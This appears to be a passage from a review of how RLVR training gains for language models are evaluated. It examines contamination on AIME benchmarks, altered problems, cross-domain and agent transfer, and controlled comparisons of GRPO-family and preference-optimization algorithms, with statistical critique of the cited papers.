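To find out how much of a gain depends on the environment, researchers have to test the model on something different. The options below are ordered from most to least similar to the training problems.

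| Test | What it can expose | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | Memorized problems, and choices made by looking at the old test | The new set may be harder, it is small, and it soon leaks |
| Old problems with altered details | Memorized answers | A memorized method still works, and the changes may make a problem harder |
| Other subjects | Skills that work only in mathematics | The model may lack the knowledge, or may gain only by learning to answer clearly |
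| Other forms of task | Habits that suit only questions with one short answer | The result depends heavily on the model and on the pair of tasks |

How widely a gain should generalize depends on what the paper claims. If a paper claims to improve mathematical reasoning, the trained model should do better on new math problems, such as next year's exam problems, but it doesn't need to get better at using a shopping website.

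### Next year's exam

Students took the two AIME'25 exams in February 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so that model can't have memorized the problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested trained models on AIME'24 and AIME'25, with ten seeds each. The table shows each model's gain over the model it started from.

| Trained model | Starting model | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
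| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 points | −0.9 points |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 7.6 | 4.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues see a "troubling overfitting trend" in the models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The results for LIMR and Oat-Zero do look like overfitting, but there are other explanations to rule out.

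Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between gains on the two exams. LIMR's gains differ by 10.9 points, or 4.8 standard errors, and Oat-Zero's by 7.2 points, or 3.4 standard errors. The choice of problems is a larger source of noise. Even for closely related models, it causes gains measured on 30 problems to vary with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the difference between gains on two exams has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. With both kinds of noise included, LIMR's difference is about 2.2 standard errors and Oat-Zero's is 1.5. The two results also aren't independent, because both use the same base model and the same 60 problems.

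AIME'25 was also harder for these models. The base model scored 20.7% on AIME'24 and 8.7% on AIME'25, so its descendants' much lower scores on the newer exam are not by themselves evidence of overfitting. Gains tend to be smaller on harder tests too. On AIME'24, LIMR multiplied the base model's odds of success by 1.7, a gain of 10 points. The same improvement in odds on AIME'25 would have raised the score from 8.7% to 13.9%, a gain of only 5.2 points. Difficulty could therefore explain about half of LIMR's shortfall, and the other half is roughly two problems. Oat-Zero's expected gain is 3.7 points, and it fell short of that by about one problem. By the same calculation, DeepScaleR's expected gain is 7.2 points, and it gained 8.0.

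There is a theoretical reason to think in terms of odds. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, analyze an objective that rewards correct answers and penalizes the model for moving away from its base. If the base model solves a problem with probability $Q$ and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best possible model solves it with probability

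$$\frac{aQ}{1-Q+aQ}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

which multiplies the odds of success by $a$. With $a = 10$, a chance of 10% rises to 53%, but a chance of 0.1% rises only to 1%. Problems that the base model almost never solves therefore contribute very little to a gain, and a hard exam has many of them.

This is an idealized result, and many RLVR runs don't use the penalty. A model can also improve from a very low starting score. Open Reasoner Zero started from a model that scored 0.0% on AIME'25 over ten scorings and reached 15.7%.

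Unfinished answers can also lower a score on a new exam. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports on a reasoning model whose training data ended in July 2024. The model solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of AIME'25. It reached a final answer on 11 of the 30 new problems, and all 11 answers were right. The paper concludes that the score fell because the new problems were harder, not because the model had memorized the older ones. That doesn't quite follow, since a model may also finish sooner on a problem it has memorized.

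For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, memorization remains a good explanation for any difference between the AIME'24 and AIME'25 results that difficulty and chance don't explain. The partial-prompt test showed that the model could recite some of the AIME'24 problems. If training made it better at recalling them, LIMR and Oat-Zero would gain on AIME'24 even if no one had tuned their methods to that test. Comparing the two years can't separate memorization from such tuning, because AIME'25 was new to both the base model and the researchers.

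### What the 2026 exams add

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* proposes a new algorithm, ConSPO. The paper reports DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's scores on three years of AIME and on HMMT'25, from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, before and after training.

| | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AIME'26 | HMMT'25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9% | 20.7% | 13.9% | 9.7% |
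| GRPO | 28.6% | 22.9% | 20.4% | 11.7% |
| ConSPO | 34.7% | 26.7% | 23.9% | 14.9% |

GRPO gained 7.7 points on AIME'24, 2.2 on AIME'25 and 6.5 on AIME'26. The small gain on AIME'25 is more likely due to the particular problems in that test than to overfitting, because if the AIME'24 gain had come mainly from memory, the AIME'26 gain should have been small too. ConSPO's lead over GRPO drops from 6.1 points on AIME'24 to between 3.2 and 3.8 on the three newer tests.

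*Seirênes* (2026), which trains models to ignore distracting additions to a problem, provides cleaner evidence because it tests them on problems published after their release. After this training, the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, released in September 2024, rose from 5.3% to 17.8% on AIME'26, which was held about 17 months later. The paper also reports a rise from 31.9% to 39.4% on HMMT's February 2026 problems for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, released in August 2025. Memorized answers can't explain these gains, though better formatting or finishing in time might.

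Another model's results by exam year are also evidence against memorization as a general explanation. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score by 8.1 points on AIME'22, 10.6 on AIME'24 and 13.1 on AIME'25. If the gains came from recalling old problems, the largest gain should have been on the oldest exam.

A new exam is a clean test only for models released before it. AIME'25 meets this condition for Qwen2.5 models but not for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which was released six months after the exam. The MathArena platform addresses this by adding competitions as they take place. Its researchers have reported signs of contamination on AIME'24, and *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites this as its reason for including a newer HMMT set.

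However, live benchmarks of this kind are small. According to *USA*, MathArena excluded the February 2026 HMMT problems that asked for proofs or constructions, which left 33. Old exams can't easily be added to increase the total, because so many of their problems are already in the training data. Even a recent exam can overlap with that data. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* had to drop one of the 15 problems from the first AIME'26 paper for this reason. Pooling recent contests is a better option. AIME'25, AIME'26 and two HMMT sets give about 120 problems, which halves the error from the choice of problems compared with a single exam.

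### Old problems with new numbers

Researchers don't have to wait for a new exam if they can alter an old one. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, replaced the numbers in AMC'23, AIME'24 and AIME'25 problems with variables and worked out the answer as a formula. One AMC problem asks for $x+y$, given that $x$ and $y$ are positive, $y^3=x^2$ and $(y-x)^2=4y^2$. If $k$ stands for the 4, the answer is

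$$(\sqrt{k}+1)^2(\sqrt{k}+2)$$

With $k=4$ this gives 36, the published answer, and with $k=9$ it gives 80. A model that has only memorized 36 will get the $k=9$ version wrong.

Each problem had up to five versions, and the "strict" score counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every version right. The trained models' strict scores fell by an average of 47.9% on AMC'23, 58.8% on AIME'24 and 72.9% on AIME'25. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that some methods rely on superficial patterns. But a strict score falls even if a model has memorized nothing. A model with a 60% chance on every version would get all five right only about 8% of the time. On AMC'23, the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning fell from 36.9% to 2.0%, a larger drop than the trained models' average.

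The "loose" score, which averages over the versions, allows a fairer comparison. Subtracting the base model's score from the trained model's score on each test shows how much of the gain from training remained when the numbers changed.

| Trained model | AMC'23, original and altered | AIME'24, original and altered | AIME'25, original and altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo (7B) | +24.5, +29.5 | +13.0, +12.5 | +7.7, +8.3 |
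| Oat-Zero (7B) | +28.7, +31.7 | +23.2, +14.4 | +4.4, +5.2 |
| DAPO (32B) | +58.9, +58.3 | +42.9, +43.0 | +33.8, +29.4 |

Most of the gains remained on the altered problems, but Oat-Zero's gain on AIME'24 shrank by 9 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found almost no gain for the same model on AIME'25, so both tests suggest that part of its AIME'24 improvement depended on the original problems. All the gains for 7-billion-parameter models in this table are probably too large, on both the original and altered problems, because the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored only 10.8% on AIME'24 here, compared with 20.7% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation.

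Altered problems also have weaknesses. Contest writers choose numbers that work out neatly, so changing them can make the arithmetic harder. Some problems depend on their exact numbers, and Yao and colleagues could alter only 24 of the 30 in AIME'24. A model may also have memorized the method for a problem, and changing the numbers doesn't reveal that.

Altering the problems in an easier test can make a real gain more visible. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) reports on a 3-billion-parameter model that already solved 85.4% of GSM8K. PPO training on seed problems raised this score by only 1.7 points, but it added 4.2 points on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, and 4.8 on GSM-Plus, another altered version, where the model had more room to improve. The same training lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 2.4 points, or about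 12 problems, which could be chance.

### Problems with false rules

In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite MATH problems by changing the rules of mathematics instead of the numbers. Each problem stated a false rule, such as that subtraction comes before multiplication, and an answer counted as correct only if it followed that rule. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH scored 41.2% on these problems and 74.8% on ordinary ones. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.0% and 64.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite what they know instead of reasoning from what the problem states.

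This may be true, but the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning contributes to it, because the results include no score for either model before training. The two sets of problems also may not match, since the 74.8% and 64.2% are identical to the models' scores on the whole MATH test, while Gemini rewrote only some of the problems.

Wrong answers on this test are also hard to interpret. One problem says that a car travels 120 km in 2 hours and defines speed as time divided by distance. The answer key gives 1/60 km/h, although the unit should be hours per kilometer. A model that answers 60 km/h may have ignored the definition or treated it as a mistake, as many people would. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model follows strange instructions. Scores from before and after training would at least show whether training had changed that.

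### How quickly a gain fades within mathematics

Chen and colleagues also tested how a gain depends on the distance between training and test problems. Their method had four steps:

1. Convert 44,785 mathematics problems into vectors with a program that gives similar texts similar vectors.
2. Flatten the vectors into a two-dimensional map and select the 2,000 problems in its most tightly packed region.
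3. Train a model on those 2,000 problems with reinforcement learning.
4. Sort the remaining problems by their distance from that region, divide them into five bands, and draw 80 test problems from each.

| Distance from the training problems | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 28.75% | 46.25% | 17.5 points |
| Second | 42.5% | 43.25% | 0.75 |
| Third | 43.75% | 43.75% | 0 |
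| Fourth | 46.25% | 45.0% | −1.25 |
| Furthest | 47.5% | 45.0% | −2.5 |

They describe the negative gains as a "performance inversion" and conclude that narrow training can be harmful. But each of the 80 problems is worth 1.25 points, so the model lost one problem in the fourth band and two in the fifth. A difference of two problems out of 80 could easily be due to chance. If they scored each problem once, the 43.25% must be an error, because it would equal 34.6 problems.

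The experiment suggests that training helps less on problems outside the training set, but it doesn't show that training does harm there. The 17.5-point gain is 14 problems, or about 2.3 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. It exceeds the average of the other four gains by about 2.2 standard errors.

The reason is less clear. Before training, the model did much worse on the closest problems than on the others, so that region may contain an unusual type of problem or an awkward answer format. Training could fix the model's trouble with either one without changing its results elsewhere. The map was also flattened with t-SNE, which keeps neighbors together but distorts larger distances, so problems in the fifth band may not be less similar to the training set than those in the second.

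### From mathematics to other subjects

Gains from mathematics can carry over to other subjects. Yang tested 20 released models on physics, all of them trained on competition mathematics. Where developers stated the training mix, physics made up about 1% of it at most, except for one model with a broader science component. At the length limits used in their training, the models gained an average of 4.6 points on physics and roughly 7 to 8 on recent contest mathematics. In 16 cases, the starting model already finished nearly all its physics answers within the limit, and the trained model was right more often on the answers it finished. The effect is modest but consistent across many training recipes.

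In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO for the same number of steps on different sets of 5,000 prompts. One set came from MATH, and a checker marked each answer right or wrong. Another contained questions from many subjects, and a small model checked the answers. A third contained ordinary chat requests, and a reward model scored the replies without seeing any correct answers. The table also includes a run on half mathematics with the checker and half chat with the reward model. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of an early GPT-4.

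| Training | MATH-500 | AIME'24–26 | GPQA | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 43.4% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.8% | 14.3% | 43.4% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects | 77.6% | 12.1% | 38.9% | 84.2% | 65.9% |
| Chat | 79.2% | 11.7% | 49.0% | 82.3% | 79.4% |
| Mathematics and chat | 81.0% | 14.1% | 46.5% | 81.7% | 76.3% |

Training on mathematics alone raised the HumanEval score by 24.4 points, or 40 more programming problems solved out of 164, which is far too many to be explained by sampling variation. It did not improve the score on GPQA, and training on many subjects did no better there.

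The most surprising result is that the chat run raised the MATH-500 score by 7.6 points, almost as much as the 8.2 points from training on mathematics with correct answers. Both kinds of training may improve some general reasoning skill. Alternatively, a base model may have general faults, such as rambling or failing to follow instructions, that almost any sensible training corrects. Yin and colleagues favor the first explanation, because only 1.8% of the base model's MATH-500 answers had correct reasoning but a badly formatted result. That is good evidence for MATH-500, but it may not apply to programming, where the transfer was largest and they posed the problems as chat requests to a model that had never been trained to chat.

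A gain on MATH-500 doesn't show that a method is especially good at teaching mathematics. The runs differed slightly more on the hardest problems, with mathematics training scoring 2.6 points higher than chat training on AIME. They differed far more in open-ended conversation. A checker that compares final answers can't reward a clear or helpful reply, and the models trained only with checkers scored well below the others on Arena-Hard.

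The gains from reinforcement learning depend on the base model as much as on the subject. When Ni and colleagues trained models with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B improved by 31.2 points on MATH-500 and by 5.2 on PharmDB, a medical dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 1.4 points on MATH-500 and by 16.7 on PharmDB. A paper that tested only mathematics would therefore have found the method powerful or almost ineffective, depending on which model it used.

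To study this with full control over what a model had seen, they pretrained tiny four-layer language models from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters, such as replacing each letter with its partner from a fixed list or moving the first letter to the end. After GRPO on one kind of puzzle, the models improved on another kind only if pretraining had included enough of it. This agrees with their formula, in which a model that starts at zero stays at zero. The result may not hold for large models.

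Training on one task can transfer well to another that builds on it. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about what a character in a story believes. The model then scored 74% on questions about what one character thinks another believes, compared with about 45% before training and 65% after supervised training. The two trained models did about equally well on the simpler questions (95% and 93%), so testing only on those would have missed most of the difference between them.

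### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent is a model that acts over many turns, for example by searching an online store and choosing a product. Its training environment is narrow in more ways than a set of mathematics problems, because it has its own commands, style of description and rules.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models separately in each of five environments, then tested all ten resulting agents in every environment. The environments were a simulated store (WebShop), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), a grid world, a crafting game and question answering with a search engine. The agents gained between 15 and 79 points in their training environment, while their average change across the other four ranged from −3.2 to +6.7 points. Across all ten agents, the average gain was 46 points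 in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others.

Transfer within an environment was much better. After training only on the easier WebShop tasks, the 7-billion-parameter agent's score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Testing the agent only on separate WebShop tasks would therefore have greatly overstated how well its skill carried over to other environments.

The average of 3.4 points also includes large changes in both directions. Training in the grid world raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4% and lowered the larger model's from 28.6% to 10.3%.

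In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory, with three seeds per experiment. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the agent became worse in an environment it hadn't trained in. Xi and colleagues also used WebShop and ALFWorld, so the two studies' results for that pair can be compared directly. The two Qwen rows in the table come from Xi and colleagues.

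| Starting model | ALFWorld score after training in WebShop | WebShop score after training in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.2% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.6% → 24.1% | 28.6% → 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% → 10.8% | 34.4% → 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with supervised warm-up | 21.9% → 17.0% | 38.3% → 30.5% |

Part of the contrast may arise because the Llama agents could hardly use WebShop until Liu and colleagues briefly trained them there, so they had a recently learned skill to lose. That doesn't explain why the first Llama agent lost 15 points in ALFWorld, where it had received no such training. One pair of environments and one model are too few to show whether agent training transfers in general.

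Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce the losses by adding irrelevant details to what the agent reads during training, such as a monitor in a household scene that displays a shopping page. These details were meant to stop the agent from relying on the exact look of one environment. Adding them raised the average score in the other environments by between 1 and 5 points in all six comparisons, usually with little effect on the environment used for training. In every case, though, the average stayed below the model's average before reinforcement learning.

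Training in several environments is the more direct remedy. Xi and colleagues report that agents trained in one environment after another learned each new one with little loss of performance in the earlier ones, and that mixing the environments gave the best overall balance. But an environment used in training can no longer serve as a held-out test, so researchers who train this way need to set another one aside.

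## Comparing algorithms with everything else held equal

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by training every algorithm themselves, using the same starting model, dataset, codebase and amount of compute. Any difference that remains should come from the algorithms or from chance. This is expensive, and few researchers do it thoroughly. The comparisons that come close suggest that many variants of GRPO differ by less than the variation between training runs. For three of the best-known algorithms, there is also a mathematical reason to expect only small differences.

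### One number behind three algorithms

With right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick show, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO differ in what they do with one number, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Write $s_i$ for the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make answer $i$ more likely. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of these directions over the right answers and $\bar s_-$ the average over the wrong ones. Dr. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of $1-k/G$ and each wrong one $-k/G$, so its update for the problem is

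$$\frac{1}{G}\left[k\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)\bar s_+ - (G-k)\frac{k}{G}\,\bar s_-\right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) = \sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

GRPO divides every advantage by $\sigma$, which leaves $\sigma(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. DAPO also divides by $\sigma$ but replaces any group in which $\sigma$ is zero.

On any one problem, then, the three algorithms push the model in the same direction, toward its right answers and away from its wrong ones. Only the strength of the push differs. For groups of eight:

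| Right answers | GRPO's advantage for a right answer | For a wrong answer | Strength under GRPO and DAPO (σ) | Strength under Dr. GRPO (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Dr. GRPO's numbers are all smaller, but the usual optimizers largely cancel out the overall size of the updates, so the relative strengths between groups matter more. A group with one right answer gets an update 66% as strong as an evenly split group's under GRPO, and 44% as strong under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight than Dr. GRPO to problems the model rarely or almost always solves.

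Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on a real collection of about 215,000 problems. With very large groups, the problems that a model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 24.7% of the training signal under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. The gap is smaller because small groups of answers to such problems are usually all right or all wrong, and so contribute nothing. Moving less than 3% of the training signal would probably not change AIME scores by several points.

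Comparing DAPO with GRPO by training step does not account for the extra answers DAPO generates to replace groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. If 44% of groups are like this, DAPO has to sample about 229 groups to fill a batch with 128 useful ones. Over the same number of steps, it would then generate almost 80% more answers than GRPO.

The identity is exact only for the first update on each batch, before clipping can take effect. It also leaves out the other changes in Dr. GRPO and DAPO, such as how they average over answers of different lengths. Bay and Yearick checked it in a simulation with one adjustable parameter per problem, not in a language model.

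Comparing two nearly identical algorithms gives a rough measure of noise. RLOO, another common algorithm, subtracts the average reward of the *other* answers in the group. For a group of $G$ answers, the result is Dr. GRPO's advantage multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, a constant that makes little practical difference, so the two should score about the same. *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters using both, and the averages over six benchmarks differed by only 0.2 and 0.3 points. But the larger RLOO model was 5.4 points ahead of the Dr. GRPO one on AIME'24 and 2.9 points behind on AIME'25. The two implementations may treat answer length differently, but a five-point lead on one AIME test is still weak evidence that an algorithm is better, because two nearly identical algorithms can produce it.

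The average scores of GRPO, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO were within 1.0 point of each other on the smaller model and within 2.4 points on the larger one.

### About 240 runs in one codebase

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared a wider range of methods using a framework called OXRL. Li did about 240 training runs on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, nearly all using GSM8K problems. Most of the methods are not RLVR. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and its relatives IPO, KTO and SimPO learn from stored answers labeled as better or worse, so the model doesn't produce new answers for a checker during training. Li also tested SFT. Li calls the standard form of GRPO "SGRPO".

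For GSM8K, the table separates strict from lenient answer extraction.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B, strict | MATH, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B, strict | GSM8K, 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0% | 26.6% | not run | not run |
| SFT | 54.4% | 27.0% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | not reported | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

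With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best and worst methods are 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, or 27 problems out of 5,000. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. A simpler explanation is that training hardly changed the models' performance on other tasks, in which case those tasks can't show which method is better. On three general benchmarks, every trained model averaged within 0.3 points of the untrained one.

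SGRPO's lead over SFT on GSM8K looks real. All three SGRPO runs scored higher than all three SFT runs, and the 3.6-point gap is nearly seven standard errors. But compute wasn't equal, since an SGRPO run took about 12 times as many GPU-hours as an SFT run.

Li claims that the rankings reverse with model size, because SimPO moves from last place with the 1.5-billion-parameter model to first with the 7-billion one. But under lenient scoring, SimPO is fourth of five at the larger size, and neither answer extractor is clearly the right one. SFT, however, falls from first of the five methods to last under both scoring rules. Li ran no form of GRPO on the two larger models, so the reversal doesn't show how RLVR algorithms rank at different sizes.

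The results for the 3-billion-parameter model depend even more on the extractor. With SFT, its strict score rose about 7 points, from 10.7% to about 18%, while its lenient score fell about 19 points, from 62.9% to 44.3%.

A shared codebase prevents one method from running on worse code than another, as happened to the SFT baselines with the DeepSpeed bug. But a mistake in the shared code can affect every method. OXRL failed to pass the training seed to the PyTorch component that orders the data, so most runs with different seeds produced exactly the same model. DPO scored 51.18% with all three seeds, which made it look perfectly stable. After Li fixed the bug, the three runs scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original score. Li reran the main methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three seeds, but many results at other sizes still come from a single seed.

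### Twenty versions of one method

In the largest part of the study, Li trained DPO and 19 variants with five seeds each, for 100 runs in total. None of the variants was significantly better than plain DPO under Li's test, but the test was very strict.

With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about one useless variant would pass by luck on average. Li therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, and required a *p*-value below 0.0026. (A *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.) Two variants, ORPO and DPOP, led DPO by 4.1 and 3.9 points, but their *p*-values of 0.013 and 0.019 were too high to pass. DPO's five scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so ORPO would have needed to lead by about 6 points to pass.

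Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1 point. But with five runs per method and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the sample-size formula gives an 80% chance only for gains of about 4 points, even without the correction. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a useless variant from one that adds 2 or 3 points, and ORPO and DPOP may well be better than DPO on this task. New runs of ORPO and DPO alone would be a quick way to find out, since each takes less than half an hour.

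The standard deviations are puzzling. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants had exactly the same final training loss with all five seeds, apparently because of the seed bug. The five models for each of those variants should then have been identical, and their scores should have been too, because Li always took the most likely next token. Yet every variant in the results has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points.

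The only significant difference was that SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO, which may be due to its settings. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the better and worse answers, multiplies the difference by β, and tries to make the result exceed a target γ. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, so the difference would have to reach 5, which means making each token of the better answer about 150 times as likely, on average, as each token of the worse one. Training could hardly reach that target, so it would keep pushing toward it.

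Two of the three GRPO variants had similar trouble. With CISPO, which limits the weight that any one token can have in the update, the smallest model's GSM8K score fell from 19.6% before training to 0.15%. GSPO barely changed that model's score. Using the same code and settings for every method doesn't ensure that the settings suit each one, so these failures don't show that the algorithms are bad.

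Li, the paper's only author, completed the study with about 235 GPU-hours, so the short runs and single seeds are understandable. The DPO results show how easily small changes can look like improvements, but they are only indirect evidence about RLVR. In RLVR, the model generates its own training data, so a change to the algorithm also changes the data it later learns from.

### Simple recipes that keep up

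If many additions to GRPO do little, a plain version with enough training should match the complicated ones. *JustRL* (He, Qu et al., 2025) tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, using GRPO with DAPO's higher clipping limit. Training ran for 4,380 steps in one stage, with fixed settings and no length penalty. The model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks. ProRL-V2, which started from the same model and used nine training stages with changing settings, averaged 53.1%.

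The 1.8-point lead isn't strong evidence that the simple recipe is better. A single mathematics contest, BRUMO, accounts for a third of it, and each recipe was trained only once. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 to 2 points, a recipe exactly as good as ProRL-V2 would lead by at least this much 10% to 26% of the time. On a second starting model, the simple recipe led a method called QuestA by only 0.5 points.

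But the argument for simplicity holds even if the two models only tie. The evidence for a tie is much better, because both models improved on the starting model's 37.7% by more than 15 points, so the nine stages may not have been necessary.

JustRL also reports using half the compute of ProRL-V2, but that figure assumes that ProRL-V2 discarded half of its sampled groups because their answers were all correct or all incorrect. If it discarded none, the two budgets would be about equal. Both estimates use the maximum length of each answer, not the number of tokens the models actually generated.

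The study isn't a controlled comparison of algorithms, since the training data, checker and number of steps also differed. Training length alone could explain a lot of the difference in scores. DeepScaleR, an earlier model from the same starting point, averaged 44.9%, but its training run generated only about a fifth as many answers. Comparing a new algorithm with the released DeepScaleR model may mostly measure the difference in training length.

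Adding DAPO's penalty for overlong answers to the simple recipe lowered its AIME'24 score from about 55% to 50%, and adding a more forgiving checker as well lowered it to 45%. These are single runs, but the models also became much less varied in their choice of words, so the changes did affect training. The same length penalty had helped in DAPO's own experiments, so its value seems to depend on the rest of the recipe.

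Carrino and colleagues tested a simplified GRPO without clipping, which is REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, with GRPO's group-based advantages. It scored higher than GRPO by a point or less on the English mathematics averages. Across nine benchmarks and three models, it won 17 comparisons, lost nine and tied one. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, a result at least that good would happen about 8% of the time. The comparisons also aren't independent, because all nine results for a given method and model come from the same training run.

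The two algorithms may also have been nearly the same in practice, since removing clipping has no effect if a trainer makes only one update per batch of answers.

Comparing answers within a group and learning from failures, by contrast, both seem to be important, and nearly all the popular variants of GRPO do both. When Carrino and colleagues kept REINFORCE but stopped subtracting the group's average from the reward, the English averages fell by 3.9, 7.4 and 1.2 points. Learning only from the better answers in each group was even worse for the smallest model, which ended below its untrained score.

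### Techniques that work only under some conditions

Papers also disagree about which small changes help. In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several separately in one framework. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using both the base versions and the "aligned" versions that Qwen had trained further. Each training set had 5,000 easy, medium or hard problems.

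| Technique | Where it helped | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Not dividing by the standard deviation | Easy training problems | Hard problems, where it made little difference |
| Raising the upper clipping limit | Aligned models | Base models, where it did little or did harm |
| Averaging over tokens instead of answers | Base models | Aligned models, where averaging over answers was mostly better |
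| Ignoring answers cut off by the length limit | A limit of 8,000 tokens | A limit of 20,000 tokens |

Liu and colleagues explain the result in the first row by noting that when nearly all answers are right, the standard deviation is tiny, so dividing by it makes the updates dangerously large. In that experiment they used the standard deviation of the whole batch, which can become very small. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, which is never below 0.33 in a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, so the division can enlarge an update by at most a factor of three. The result is a reason to be careful with batch-wide division on easy data, but much weaker evidence for dropping GRPO's version.

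They also found that the best clipping limit varied with model size. The aligned 4-billion-parameter model did best at 1.32, the highest limit they tried, and the 8-billion-parameter one did best at 1.28. They report that a method with just two techniques beat GRPO and DAPO. It averages the loss over tokens, and it normalizes rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

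These findings would explain why two careful teams can disagree about whether the same technique works. They also point to more ways a comparison can unfairly favor a new method, such as testing it on base models against a version of GRPO that averages over answers. But the evidence for each row is limited. The shaded bands around the learning curves show how much each curve fluctuates, not how much repeated runs differ. The aligned models also improved by only about 2 points in the baseline runs, which left little room for one technique to outperform another.

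### Evidence that the algorithm matters

The clearest case for a better algorithm is one where the old algorithm fails completely. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. An update to the model can change which experts process a token, and the token's probability may then jump for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. Zheng, Liu and colleagues, who proposed GSPO, found that about 10% of the chosen experts changed after each update in a 30-billion-parameter model. The resulting jumps in probability disrupt GRPO's token-by-token clipping, and GSPO smooths them out by averaging over the whole answer. A run that finishes where another collapses is much better evidence than a two-point gain, and this explanation for the difference is plausible. The advantage may not carry over to the models in most papers, which are small and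 have no experts to switch between.

*AgentGym-RL* (2025), a framework for training agents over many turns, reports that GRPO did far better than REINFORCE++, which compares each attempt with the whole batch instead of with other attempts at the same task. When a batch contains both easy and hard tasks, an ordinary success on an easy task can score well above the batch average, and the model learns less about which of its choices mattered. This fits Carrino and colleagues' finding that comparisons within a group are important.

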